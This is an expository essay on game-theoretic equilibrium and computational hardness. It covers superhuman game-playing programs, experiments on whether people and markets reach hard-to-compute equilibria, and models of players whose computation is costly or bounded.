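Programs have since beaten the best people at two-player games with far more hidden information than poker. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what an opposing piece is only when it fights one of their own. Each player has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an estimate of 10⁵³⁵ states for the whole game.

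DeepMind's DeepNash was the first program to play Stratego at a high level. In 2022 it won 42 of 50 online games against people and reached the top three on a popular Stratego site, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer*. But the best human players were still ahead until Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, introduced Ataraxos, which cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

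Ataraxos learns by playing against itself. In games with hidden information, simple forms of self-play can cycle, as exponential weights do in the Heads-and-Tails game. To prevent that, Sokota and colleagues pull the strategy toward random play and limit how much it can change at each update. As training goes on, they weaken the pull and make the updates smaller. They found that weakening the pull too fast made the program randomize too little, which often left it easy to exploit.

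They then paid Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time, to play 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. He knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and he earned a bonus for every win or draw, so he had time and reason to look for weaknesses. He won one game and drew four. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

Poker programs that solve a hand as it unfolds consider every situation that common knowledge allows. Two-player hold'em has at most about 1.6 million of these, but Fog of War chess, which hides every square that a player's own pieces can't move to, can have as many as 10¹⁸. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program that samples a few hundred positions and ignores those that matter only through long chains of "I know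 that you know that I know". It then finds an approximate equilibrium of the small game that remains.

Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that this shortcut isn't always sound in theory, but Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player 16–4 on an ordinary computer. It also played better when it didn't fully follow the mixed strategies it computed. A version limited to at most the three most likely moves, and to a single move when mixing looked unsafe, scored 70% against one without this limit.

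The most recent of these programs uses even less theory. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that learned a real-time strategy game with hidden information by playing against itself and being rewarded for winning. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

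The games are too large for anyone to check these strategies against a perfect opponent, as Bowling and colleagues did for limit hold'em. Having a person look for weaknesses over 20 games is also a much weaker test than Lisý and Bowling's. These results show that programs can find strong strategies in very large zero-sum games, but the strategies may still be far from equilibrium.

### More than two players

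In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game on average, so it is worth computing even if the player doesn't know how the opponent will play.

The guarantee no longer holds with a third player. Duane Szafron and colleagues studied a three-player version of Kuhn's game, with a fourth card, and found equilibria in which the second player always loses an average of 1/48 of a chip per hand. Without changing that average, the second player can decide how the other two players' results split between them, so the first player can follow an equilibrium strategy perfectly and still do worse because of the second player's choice.

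Players may also choose strategies from different equilibria. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) illustrates this with a game in which lemonade sellers choose places around a circular lake and want to be as far apart as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each seller independently computes an equilibrium and takes a place from it, they will probably end up unevenly spaced, and someone will want to move.

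Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. It had no guarantee of being close to an equilibrium, and even an equilibrium strategy wouldn't have protected it from losing. It won because its strategy happened to work well against people, which is an empirical fact about poker. Zhang and Sandholm note that Pluribus wouldn't have been feasible without shortcuts specific to the game. Six-player poker is also probably easier than most six-player games, because many hands soon come down to two players and the rules forbid teaming up.

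Diplomacy is a much harder case. Seven players compete for control of Europe, and they need allies to do well, but their promises aren't binding. A program that learns only from copies of itself may settle on conventions that people don't share. For example, two copies that want to eat together might learn to always choose a Thai restaurant over an Italian one. That is an equilibrium, but if one of them then has to meet a person who always chooses the Italian restaurant, they will end up in different places.

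Researchers at Meta therefore kept their Diplomacy programs close to human play. Anton Bakhtin and colleagues did this for a version of the game without messages. Cicero, which played the full game including negotiation in 2022, also needed models of how people behave. Even building a good player required data on human play that no equilibrium calculation could supply, and forecasting the game would require the same data.

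Sokota and colleagues also used their method to set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. But the method trained its players together, so their scores don't show how well one of them would understand a stranger's hints.

### How close were the professionals?

Matches against programs also put a lower bound on how exploitable people are. When players take turns as dealer, an equilibrium player at least breaks even on average. The four professionals lost 0.147 big blinds per hand to Libratus, so, apart from luck, a perfect opponent could have won at least that much from them. That loss is about a fifth of what they would have lost by folding every hand. Niemeijer scored 15% against Ataraxos, while an equilibrium player would have scored about 50%.

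These players had become very good at beating other people without reaching equilibrium, though they were about as well placed to reach it by practice as anyone could be. They had played for years, for money or titles, with quick feedback and fixed rules. Their interests were also directly opposed, and low-regret learning is known to lead to equilibrium in that case.

They were right about some things, however. In heads-up limit hold'em, most experts thought the dealer should open by raising rather than just calling. In the solution by Bowling and colleagues, the dealer calls only 0.06% of the time and otherwise raises or folds. The solution differs from human play on other points. Some strong players, as dealer, often made the last raise the rules allow in the first round, which the solution almost never does, even with two aces. Most players also folded too many hands when they were not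 the dealer.

These comparisons rely on discussions with one former professional rather than on a count of recorded hands. They also use only one equilibrium, and play may differ in others. But together with the match results, they suggest that the professionals had found many of the broad principles of equilibrium play and were still making expensive mistakes in the details.

Professionals now train with solvers, programs that compute approximate equilibria for situations the user chooses. This may have moved their play closer to equilibrium. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) asserts as background, without measuring it, that real opponents still "consistently deviate from equilibrium".

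Online sites and televised tournaments record billions of hands a year, so an economist could compare hands from before and after solvers became common to see whether play moved closer to equilibrium. But players usually don't show their cards when a hand ends in a fold, so the records show how often someone bets but not always with what. A player could match the solver's bluffing frequency but bluff with the wrong hands. Good players also leave equilibrium on purpose when they think an opponent is weak, which would look the same in the records as failing to find it.

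If the comparison did show professionals moving toward the solvers' strategies, equilibrium would be a better forecast of professional poker. It wouldn't be evidence that people find equilibria by themselves, because the professionals would be following advice from someone who had already done the computation. The same could happen in other huge games with two opposed players, since poker shows that size alone doesn't prevent an excellent approximation. But neither linear programming nor low regret reliably finds an equilibrium for two firms whose interests partly agree, and if an adviser did find one, following it would protect a firm only if its rival followed it too.

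## Do people and markets reach solutions that are hard to compute?

According to the laptop argument, people won't reach an equilibrium that is too hard to compute. The argument doesn't imply that they will reach easy ones, and in experiments they often don't. This makes it difficult to test, because people who miss a hard equilibrium might have missed an easy one too.

### Easy games that people get wrong

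In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked groups of 15 to 18 people in a classroom to each choose a number from 0 to 100. In three sessions, the person closest to half the average won 20 Deutschmarks (about $13). The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, because half of any positive average is below the average, so somebody could do better with a lower number. Finding this equilibrium takes almost no computation.

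In the first round nobody chose 0. The average was 27, so the best number to choose was about 13.5. Nagel suggests that people start from 50, the middle of the range, and reason a step or two from there. Someone who expects the others to average 50 chooses 25, and someone who expects the others to choose 25 chooses 12.5. Almost half of the players chose numbers near one of these two steps, both in these sessions and in four others where the target was two-thirds of the average. At most 10% went beyond the second step.

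Choosing 0, the equilibrium, would have lost. Nearly 30% of the players who aimed for half the average chose numbers close to 12.5, which was about the best reply to what the others did. These players may have avoided the equilibrium because they expected, correctly, that the others wouldn't play it. But the 6% of players who chose numbers above 50 made a mistake. Half the average can't be more than 50, so a higher number never does better than 50.

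Each group played four rounds and saw everyone's numbers after each one. When the target was half the average, more than half of the choices in the last round were below 1, although only three of the 48 players chose 0. When the target was two-thirds of the average, only one of 67 players chose a number below 1 in the last round.

In three other sessions the target was four-thirds of the average, so everyone choosing 100 was an equilibrium. By the fourth round, 68% of players chose 100. It was the best choice from the second round on in these sessions, while in the others the best choice kept falling as the players adjusted. The groups therefore approached equilibrium at very different speeds, although all the equilibria are trivial to compute.

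*Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) compares pairs of games that people played only once. In one game of each pair, people behaved much as equilibrium predicts. In the other, which had different payoffs, their behavior was far from the prediction. According to an earlier version of the paper, Goeree and Holt chose payoff changes that leave the equilibrium prediction the same.

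Similarly, raising Row's prize from 2 to 9 in the Heads-and-Tails game doesn't change Row's equilibrium mix, but a person might well play Heads more often when it could win 9.

The two games in such a pair are about equally easy for a computer to solve, so the hardness of computing an equilibrium can't explain why people play one as predicted and not the other. The pairs also cast doubt on the games where the prediction succeeds. If people move away from equilibrium after a payoff change that shouldn't affect their play, they probably hadn't worked out the equilibrium before the change.

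### What makes a small game difficult for people

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They generated 1,208 two-player games with two actions per player, which gave 2,416 different decisions because people could play either side. Each of 4,673 Americans played 20 games online for a bonus of up to 50 cents, with a new opponent every time and no feedback between games. Every game had an equilibrium in which each player chooses a single action, and a computer can find it by checking the four cells of the payoff table.

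Zhu and colleagues scored theories on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for a neural network trained on the same kind of data. Nash equilibrium scored 24%. A model in which people dislike risk, make errors and assume their opponent chooses at random scored 82%.

The errors in this model follow a formula. If action A is worth *d* more than action B on average, a player chooses A with probability

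1 / (1 + e^(−η*d*)).

The parameter η measures how strongly people respond to the difference. If A is worth 10 points more, people choose it 88% of the time when η is 0.2, but only 62% of the time when η is 0.05. When Zhu and colleagues assumed two steps of reasoning and let the noise parameters vary from game to game, the score rose to 96%. Most of the improvement came from modeling how well people responded to their own beliefs, and less from modeling how they judged their opponents.

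They then looked for features of a game that are associated with a low η and combined them into an index of complexity. A game scores higher if, for example, its equilibrium takes more steps of reasoning to find or the trade-offs between its actions are harder to judge. The index also depends on the size and spread of the payoffs and on how unequally the players share them.

In games that score high on the index, people's choices depend less on which action is better, so their play is closer to a coin toss and further from an equilibrium in which each player always picks one action. But the index measures only this source of error. People can also miss the equilibrium of a low-scoring game, for example by responding perfectly to a wrong guess about their opponent.

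The index also worked on 500 new games with another 1,008 people. They took longer on the more complex games and felt less sure of their answers. Both correlations were weak, at 0.23 and 0.24, so the index explains only 5% or 6% of the differences between games in time taken or confidence.

These games are all the same size, so complexity theory can't be used to distinguish between them. Why a person finds a small game difficult is therefore a separate question from why large games are intractable.

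### A lottery nobody could solve by hand

People can also come close to an equilibrium that they couldn't calculate. *Testing Game Theory in the Field* (2011) studies a Swedish lottery in which each player picked a positive whole number, and the lowest number picked by only one person won. Nobody wins if no number is picked exactly once, according to the online appendix by Östling, Wang and colleagues.

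With three players and the numbers 1 to 3, there is an equilibrium in which everyone picks 1 about 46% of the time, and 2 and 3 about 27% of the time each. A player who picks 1 wins if neither of the others does, which has a probability of 0.54², or about 0.29. A player who picks 2 wins if the others both pick 1 or both pick 3, which has a probability of 0.46² + 0.27², also about 0.29. A player who picks 3 has the same chance of winning.

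For large crowds, Östling and colleagues assume that the number of players varies at random in a standard way (a Poisson distribution). Let *x*ₖ be the average number of people who pick *k*. The chance that nobody else picks *k* is then e^(−*x*ₖ), and the chance that exactly one other person does is *x*ₖ · e^(−*x*ₖ). To win with *k*, a player needs nobody else to pick *k* and no lower number to have exactly one taker. In equilibrium every number must be equally likely to win, which requires

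e^(*x*ₖ₊₁) = e^(*x*ₖ) − *x*ₖ.

If *n* people play on average and there is no upper limit on the numbers they can pick, adding these equations gives *x*₁ = ln(*n* + 1). Each later value can then be calculated from the one before it. With 50,000 players, about 11 should pick 1, very slightly fewer should pick 2, and practically nobody should go above 5,200.

Few people who buy a lottery ticket could work this out. Wang and Östling report in *Field and Lab Convergence in Poisson LUPI Games*, an earlier version of the study, that in the early rounds players picked very low and very high numbers too often and avoided round ones. They attribute the main errors to players who reason only a few steps ahead and make mistakes, much like Nagel's players. With experience, play moved surprisingly close to the equilibrium, though some differences remained. Play in a smaller laboratory version of the game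 followed the same pattern.

The players approached an equilibrium that was too hard for them to calculate. This is good evidence for Nash's mass-action reading, in which a population finds an equilibrium that its members don't calculate. But it isn't evidence against the laptop argument, because a laptop can compute the lottery's equilibrium in well under a second with the formula above. Nobody has shown that a crowd can approach an equilibrium that is too hard for a computer to find.

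### Filling a knapsack

A better test needs a problem that gets hard for computers too. Peter Bossaerts, Carsten Murawski and their co-authors have used the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Each item has a value and a weight, and the task is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

A simple way to fill a knapsack is the greedy method, which takes the items with the most value per unit of weight first. Suppose the limit is 2, and there are three items:

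| Item | Value | Weight | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The greedy method takes A, finds that B no longer fits, and adds C, for a total of 3. Taking B alone would give 3.5. The researchers measure a problem's difficulty by how many items a solver has to put in before the greedy method completes the best knapsack. The difficulty here is one, since the solver must start with B. Someone who doesn't know which items to start with has to try many combinations, and their number grows quickly with the difficulty.

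In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack problems, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt. People found the best solution in 37% of attempts, compared with about 10% expected from random search. They succeeded less often on problems that were harder by a measure derived from computer algorithms.

Even so, the average knapsack they submitted was worth 97.4% of the best one, while a knapsack filled at random would have been worth 85.3%. People got closer to the best value on the problems that fewer of them solved. A forecast that they would do nearly as well as possible would have been right, but no one could have worked out from it which items they chose.

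### Do prices reveal the answer?

Some economists would expect a market to do better than its members. A single trader who has solved the problem can profit from wrong prices, and that trading should push prices toward the right ones. Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues tested this in *Asset Pricing under Computational Complexity* (2018) with 78 students in Melbourne, in four sessions of 18 or 20.

The students worked on five knapsack problems with 10 to 12 items each. While they worked, they could trade securities, one for each item. A security paid a dollar if its item was in the best knapsack and nothing otherwise. Everyone had all the information from the start, so correct prices would have been a dollar for the items in the best knapsack and zero for the rest.

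In every session, at least one student solved each problem, but the prices never revealed the solution. In one round, a security that turned out to be worthless traded between 25 and 95 cents and finished at 60.

To measure how much the prices revealed, Bossaerts and colleagues treated each item's last price as the probability that it belonged in the best knapsack. They used these probabilities to fill 10,000 knapsacks at random, and scored each knapsack by the share of items it correctly included or left out. The score was 78% on the easiest problem and fell to 68%, 64%, 57% and 52% as the problems got harder. Tossing a coin for every item would score 50% on average. The share of students who solved the problem fell from 60% on the easiest to 6% on the hardest.

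The students' own knapsacks scored better on average than the prices did at every level of difficulty, though the difference was statistically significant for only three of the five problems. Students who found the solution earned 8.21 Australian dollars per problem from trading, and the rest earned 5.11. They may have failed to move the prices further because they couldn't be sure they were right. The software didn't tell them, and checking that no better knapsack exists is as hard as finding the best one. The rules also stopped them from selling securities they didn't own.

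The prices still helped somewhat. When the security for an item was cheap, students who had wrongly put that item in their knapsack early on were more likely to take it out.

Bossaerts and colleagues varied the difficulty of the problems separately from the number of possible full knapsacks. The quality of the prices depended on the difficulty and not on the number, as we would expect from the laptop argument. However, there was only one problem at each level of difficulty, so anything else unusual about one of them could have affected the trend.

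None of the problems was hard for a computer, either. Twelve items can be combined in only 4,096 ways, and a laptop can check them all instantly. This market therefore failed on problems outside the scope of Jain's slogan, which is about solutions a laptop can't find.

A market with a different design did much better. *Resource allocation, computational complexity, and market design* reports three experiments on knapsack problems. When traders had a single, carefully chosen security for each problem, prices became accurate and knowledge of the solution spread. So the poor prices in the first experiment were partly due to the market's design. But if choosing the right security requires knowing the solution, this design can only spread a solution that somebody has already found.

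### When mistakes help a market settle

A more recent experiment suggests that computational difficulty can even help a market reach equilibrium. In *How Computational Complexity Can Restore General Equilibrium in Markets with Indivisible Goods*, a working paper by Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), 180 people traded three goods that came only in whole units. There were two units of each good for every three buyers, and all the buyers had the same budget and valued the goods equally.

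In an example from the paper, the goods are worth 1,200, 2,400 and 3,000 to each buyer, who has 3,200 to spend. For the market to clear, a third of the buyers must end up with each possible pair. In a Walrasian equilibrium, the prices are 100, 1,300 and 1,900. Every pair then leaves a buyer with goods and cash worth 5,400 in total, so buyers don't mind which pair they get.

At prices of 500, 1,300 and 1,700, the pairs leave a buyer with 5,000, 5,200 or 5,600. If every buyer found the best pair, they would all want it and the market wouldn't clear. It can clear if a third of the buyers use the greedy method and get the worst pair, a third search a little more carefully and get the middle one, and a third find the best one.

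In the experiment, prices settled at levels that made the buyers' problem difficult, and buyers ended up with markedly different gains. This happened even when the budget was large enough for a Walrasian equilibrium to exist. Prices were stable even though some buyers had not found their best purchase.

But a buyer choosing among three goods has only eight bundles to compare, so NP-hardness can't be why these buyers missed the best one. They more likely lacked the time or patience to compare bundles while prices were changing.

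### An experiment that varies only the hardness

None of these experiments varies only how hard an equilibrium is for a computer to find. The knapsack market comes closest, but the hard part there was valuing the securities, and the right prices are obvious once someone knows the best knapsack.

Researchers could run a better test with a network game. Each participant repeatedly chooses between two actions, and their payoff depends on their own action and those of three others. Each participant's payoff table then has only 16 entries, however many people are in the network.

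In half of the groups, the players would be connected in a ladder with its ends joined, so that each person has one neighbor on either side and one across. A computer can find an approximate equilibrium by working along the ladder and keeping track of a few players at a time. The other groups would have tangled networks, for which no known method is fast in every case. Many tangled networks are probably easy to solve, so the researchers would first run several algorithms on many of them and keep only those that all the algorithms solve slowly. They would also match the two kinds of network on the range of payoffs and on how many players have to randomize, since people may find randomizing difficult even when an equilibrium is easy to compute.

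The groups should come in several sizes, say 12, 24, 48 and 96 people. Zhu and colleagues recruited thousands of people online, so these sizes are realistic. If the laptop argument applies to people, the tangled groups should fall further behind the ladder groups as the networks grow.

The researchers would measure how close a group is to equilibrium by calculating how much anyone could gain by switching actions, given how often each person has recently chosen each action. They could also give some of the tangled groups an equilibrium that a computer had found in advance. If those groups follow it and the others never reach one, the others failed because they couldn't find an equilibrium, not because they were unwilling to play one.

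If the ladder groups also stay far from equilibrium, the result would resemble Nagel's first round, and we would learn little about computational hardness. If both kinds of group settle equally quickly even with 96 people, economists would have less reason to worry about hardness in groups of that size, though it could still matter in a market with millions of traders.

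## What happens to equilibrium when computation has a cost?

Payoff tables usually leave out the effort of choosing. A player who spends a week on a decision gets the same payoff as one who guesses and picks the same action. Some researchers have therefore included players' limits in the game, so that an equilibrium must be worthwhile for players who need to economize on memory or time.

### Counting to the last round

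This work began with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. In equilibrium both defect and get −3, although both could have had 3.

Suppose two players know they will play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both defect then. That leaves no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In equilibrium they defect every time, but people in experiments often cooperate.

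In the mid-1980s Abraham Neyman and Ariel Rubinstein each replaced the players with finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, needs two states. Neyman limited how many states a player could have, while Rubinstein made players prefer machines with fewer states.

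Against tit for tat, the most profitable plan is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in round 100, which earns 2 extra. An automaton needs at least 100 states to follow this plan. With fewer, it must enter some state twice during the 100 rounds, and as long as the other player keeps cooperating, it then repeats the same loop of states, so it must have already been in its round-100 state in an earlier round. If the automaton defects in that state, it has already defected in that earlier round, which gains 2 but loses at least 6 in the next round. So if neither player can have more than 99 states, both playing tit for tat is an equilibrium, and they cooperate in all 100 rounds.

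Cooperation can survive even when the players have enough memory to count the rounds. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, summarizes Neyman's theorem. Roughly, if both players have between √*n* and *n*² states in a game of *n* rounds, there is an equilibrium in which each averages more than 2.5 per round. In such equilibria, the players make some random moves that both must remember, which uses up states they could otherwise use to count. Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis later proved that constant defection is the only equilibrium if both players have at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states, or about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 rounds.

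In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2008) doubts that these equilibria explain why people cooperate, because the strategies are complex and need large automata. Constant defection also remains an equilibrium however little memory the players have, because it needs only one state and is the best response to itself. A limit on memory therefore makes cooperation possible, but it isn't enough to show that players will cooperate.

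### Choosing a program

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, generalized Rubinstein's idea from automata to computer programs. In a machine game, each player chooses a program, which may toss coins. The program reads the player's private information and prints an action. A complexity function then assigns a number to the computation, such as the running time, the memory used or the length of the program. Player *i*'s payoff is

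*u*ᵢ(*t*, *a*, *c*),

where *t* lists everyone's private information, *a* the actions, and *c* the complexity of everyone's computation. A player can therefore care about being faster than a rival as well as about the cost of their own program. In a Nash equilibrium of the machine game, no player can raise their expected payoff by choosing a different program.

Their simplest example has one player, who receives a random odd number between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹ and can say whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2 and a wrong one loses $1,000. The player can also decline to answer and take $1. Printing a fixed answer is free, but any longer computation costs $2. About one in 35 of these numbers is prime, so the programs compare like this:

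| Program | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Test the number and answer correctly | $0 |
| Always print "composite" | about −$27 |
| Always print "prime" | about −$971 |
| Always decline | $1 |

If computation were free, the player would test every number. At this price, the best program declines, and testing would be worthwhile only if it cost less than $1.

The players have to judge a program by how well it does on average over all the inputs it might receive. If the number happens to be prime, a program that always prints "prime" gives the right answer without testing it, but a player would have to test the number to know to choose that program.

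An economist who considered only testing and declining could also predict the wrong behavior in this game. Players can instead print "composite" every time, which takes almost no computation. Primes become rarer as numbers get longer. Above about 2,900 bits, fewer than one odd number in 1,002 is prime, and always printing "composite" earns more on average than declining. In another version, Halpern sets the payoffs at $10 for a right answer, −$10 for a wrong one and $1 for declining. If the number is random and 100 bits long, always printing "composite" averages more than $9.

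### When randomizing costs extra

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game, but the guarantee can fail when computation reduces players' payoffs. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose also that using a program subtracts 1 from the player's payoff if the program always plays the same action, and 2 if it randomizes.

Whatever the opponent does, some single action earns at least as much as any mix, and the charge for using it is 1 lower, so nobody randomizes in equilibrium. But if both players use fixed actions, at least one could do better by switching to the action that beats the other's. The game therefore has no equilibrium. The same argument works however small the extra charge for randomizing is.

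If randomizing lowers a player's payoff by only 0.01, though, playing each move with probability one-third is still an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.01. The lack of an exact equilibrium therefore matters for a forecast only when the reduction is large compared with the stakes.

Halpern and Pass give a second version in which the first 10,000 steps of computation are free. A program that tosses fair coins can't choose among three actions with exactly equal probability in a fixed number of tosses, because the number of possible results is a power of two. It can instead toss twice, play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads, and start again on two tails. But it may have to start again any number of times, so it always has some chance of exceeding the free steps, and again there is no equilibrium. The chance of still being undecided after 10,000 tosses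 is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, which is too small to matter to a forecaster.

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium does exist under either of two sets of conditions:

- Computation doesn't affect payoffs, there are finitely many possible inputs, outputs have a limited length, and a program can calculate all the payoffs and probabilities as accurately as needed.
- Computation may be costly, but players choose from a finite list of non-random programs and can randomize over the list for free. The inputs must again be finite in number, and the payoffs and probabilities computable.

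The second result follows from treating each program as an action and including its running cost in the payoff table. This gives an ordinary finite game, so Nash's theorem applies. The equilibrium probabilities may be irrational, but Halpern and Pass show that at least one equilibrium always has probabilities that a program can calculate to any accuracy, and that another program can then toss coins until the results determine which action to play. Assuming that randomizing has no cost is natural if a mixed strategy describes what others believe about a player, as in Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem, because then nobody has to toss a coin.

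Limits on both players can also create new equilibria. A tennis server wants to be unpredictable, but randomizing well takes concentration. A pseudorandom generator stretches a few coin tosses into a long sequence that nobody can predict much better than chance with a feasible amount of computation. If the server uses one, the receiver gains almost nothing by trying to predict the serves. As long as the effort of trying outweighs that gain, the receiver is better off not trying, and neither player wants to change strategy. A receiver with unlimited computing power would break this equilibrium by working out the original tosses. But real servers switch sides too often, which is a much simpler pattern, so this explanation works for them only if exploiting even that pattern takes receivers more effort than it is worth.

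### Thinking as a move

How much computation is worthwhile for a player can depend on what the other players do. In 2001 Kate Larson and Tuomas Sandholm introduced deliberation equilibrium, which treats the players' computations as part of their strategies.

Suppose two bidders compete in an auction where the winner pays the loser's bid. The contract for sale is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0 to one of them, who can study it before bidding or simply bid its average value of 50. Studying raises that bidder's average profit from 40 to 45 if the rival bids 10, from 0 to 25 if the rival bids 50, and from 0 to 2.5 if the rival bids 95. The bidder therefore can't decide how much to spend on studying the contract without some idea of the rival's bid, which may depend on how much the rival has studied it.

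In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) shrink a player's payoff with every step of computation. After *t* steps, a payoff is worth (1 − δ)ᵗ of its original value. A player with a faster computer has a smaller δ, because each step takes less time.

They apply this to a game in which Alice names a whole number and Bob tries to factor it. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. If computation time doesn't affect payoffs, Bob always wins, since he can factor any number eventually. Now suppose Bob's payoff halves every second. He can give up at once and get 1, or factor the number and get 2, reduced by the delay. Factoring is worthwhile only if it takes less than a second, so Alice wins if she can quickly name a number that takes longer.

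Fortnow and Santhanam prove a general version in which the players' computers keep getting faster and Bob's is at most polynomially faster than Alice's. If factoring is easy on average, Bob wins in every equilibrium. If it is hard on average, there is also an equilibrium in which Alice names a long random number and Bob gives up. Since Alice moves first, she can choose the equilibrium she prefers.

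However, Alice's win depends on the definition of equilibrium. The main definition compares Bob's program only with other fixed programs. A stricter one lets him switch programs each time computers get faster. For each speed, there is a program that contains a table of all the numbers Alice might name and their factors. Bob wins quickly with this program, so the equilibrium in which Alice wins no longer exists. Somebody would have had to factor all those numbers to write the table, but the model counts only the computation needed to run the program, not to find it.

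### Players who run in polynomial time

Cryptographers often limit computation instead of reducing players' payoffs for using it. Players may use any program whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the game. This limit has no meaning for a single game, so cryptographers consider a sequence of larger and larger games and programs that can play all of them.

Limiting players' computation can make equilibria easier to find. An infinitely repeated game has many equilibria because players can support many different outcomes by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. In 2010 Christian Borgs and colleagues showed that, with three or more players, finding even a close approximation to an equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-hard, although game theorists had hoped that having so many equilibria would make one easy to find.

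Borgs and colleagues let a player deviate to any strategy at all, including ones that would take an infeasible amount of computation. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, allow only polynomial-time deviations and let players remember earlier computations. If public-key encryption is secure and the players care enough about the future, an algorithm can then find an ε-Nash equilibrium in polynomial time. It works like this:

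1. Everyone repeats a fixed sequence of moves that gives each player an acceptable payoff.
2. If someone deviates, the others use their next moves as a code to send each other encrypted messages and agree on a secret random number.
3. They use this number to coordinate their moves and punish the deviator forever.

Secrecy matters because it lets the punishers coordinate without the deviator knowing their choices, and coordinated punishment is harsher. Suppose two punishers each choose Heads or Tails, and the deviator wins by naming a side that at least one of them chose. The deviator wins three-quarters of the time if they toss separate coins, but only half the time if both follow one secret coin. A linear program can quickly find the best coordinated punishment.

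This makes an equilibrium easy to find, but it relies on the encryption being hard to break, because a deviator who could break it would know what the other players were about to do. The result is also of limited use for forecasting. The algorithm finds one equilibrium, but similar threats would support many others, and the theorem gives no reason to think the players would choose the same one.

Some other games have no equilibrium under the polynomial limit. In *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2018) describe a contest in which each player tries to solve more puzzles than the other. In the game of size *n*, the first puzzle has about *n* possible answers, the second about *n*², and so on. If *n* is 1,000, the first three have about a thousand, a million and a billion.

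If the functions used to make these puzzles are hard enough to reverse, any polynomial-time program can reliably solve only a limited number of them, however large *n* is. A slower program that still runs in polynomial time can solve more. So whatever polynomial-time programs the players choose, either player could do better with a slower one, and there is no equilibrium. If the players had no computational limit, solving every puzzle would be an equilibrium.

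Halpern and his co-authors compare this contest to the arms race among Bitcoin miners, who keep buying better machines to solve puzzles. But miners pay for their computers and electricity. The race in the contest goes on forever only because the model deducts nothing from players' payoffs for any polynomial running time. Each puzzle takes about *n* times as long as the one before, so if each step of computation reduced the payoff even slightly, the next puzzle would eventually not be worth solving.

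A fixed time limit doesn't guarantee an equilibrium either. In another of their examples, the players first play a version of the Heads-and-Tails game, then use their remaining steps to print characters, and whoever prints more wins a bonus. Tossing a coin takes a step, so randomizing puts a player behind in the second part. This has the same effect as the penalty for randomizing in rock-paper-scissors.

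### Who chooses the program?

In a machine game, running a program lowers a player's utility but finding the best program does not, as Halpern and Pass acknowledge. If finding the program also takes computation, that should lower utility too, and players then have to work out how best to search. Counting the computation needed to work that out creates another problem of the same kind, and so on without end.

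The hardness results make this regress a computational problem as well as a philosophical one. If each player has a list of 1,000 programs and can randomize at no computation cost, the machine game is an ordinary game with 1,000 actions per player. An equilibrium exists, but finding one in such games is PPAD-hard in general. Every finite game is also a machine game with zero computation costs, so adding these costs to the payoffs can't remove the original difficulty in general, though it may make particular games easier.

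Even comparing two programs can be a problem, because a player may need to estimate the chance that a program will finish within 10,000 steps or give the right answer. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticizes Halpern and Pass for using probabilities to describe unfinished computations. Standard probability theory gives logically equivalent statements the same probability, but recognizing that two statements are equivalent may itself take a long computation. For example, "this number is prime" is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 4" if true and to "2 + 2 = 5" if false, so its probability must be one or zero. A bounded player who gives it a probability of one in 35 is being sensible but violates this requirement.

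Halpern and Pass reply that their model suits players who have enough experience to know how the programs behave. This resembles Nash's mass-action interpretation, except that people try out programs instead of actions. Such experience could teach players how much computation each program takes and how well it does, but reaching an equilibrium this way can still take impractically long.

Halpern and Pass also suggest a model in which a player starts with a few familiar programs. One of the player's options is to think, which may add new programs to the list or improve the estimates for old ones. At each moment the player takes whichever option looks best, so it doesn't have to search through all possible programs first. They present this as a direction for research.

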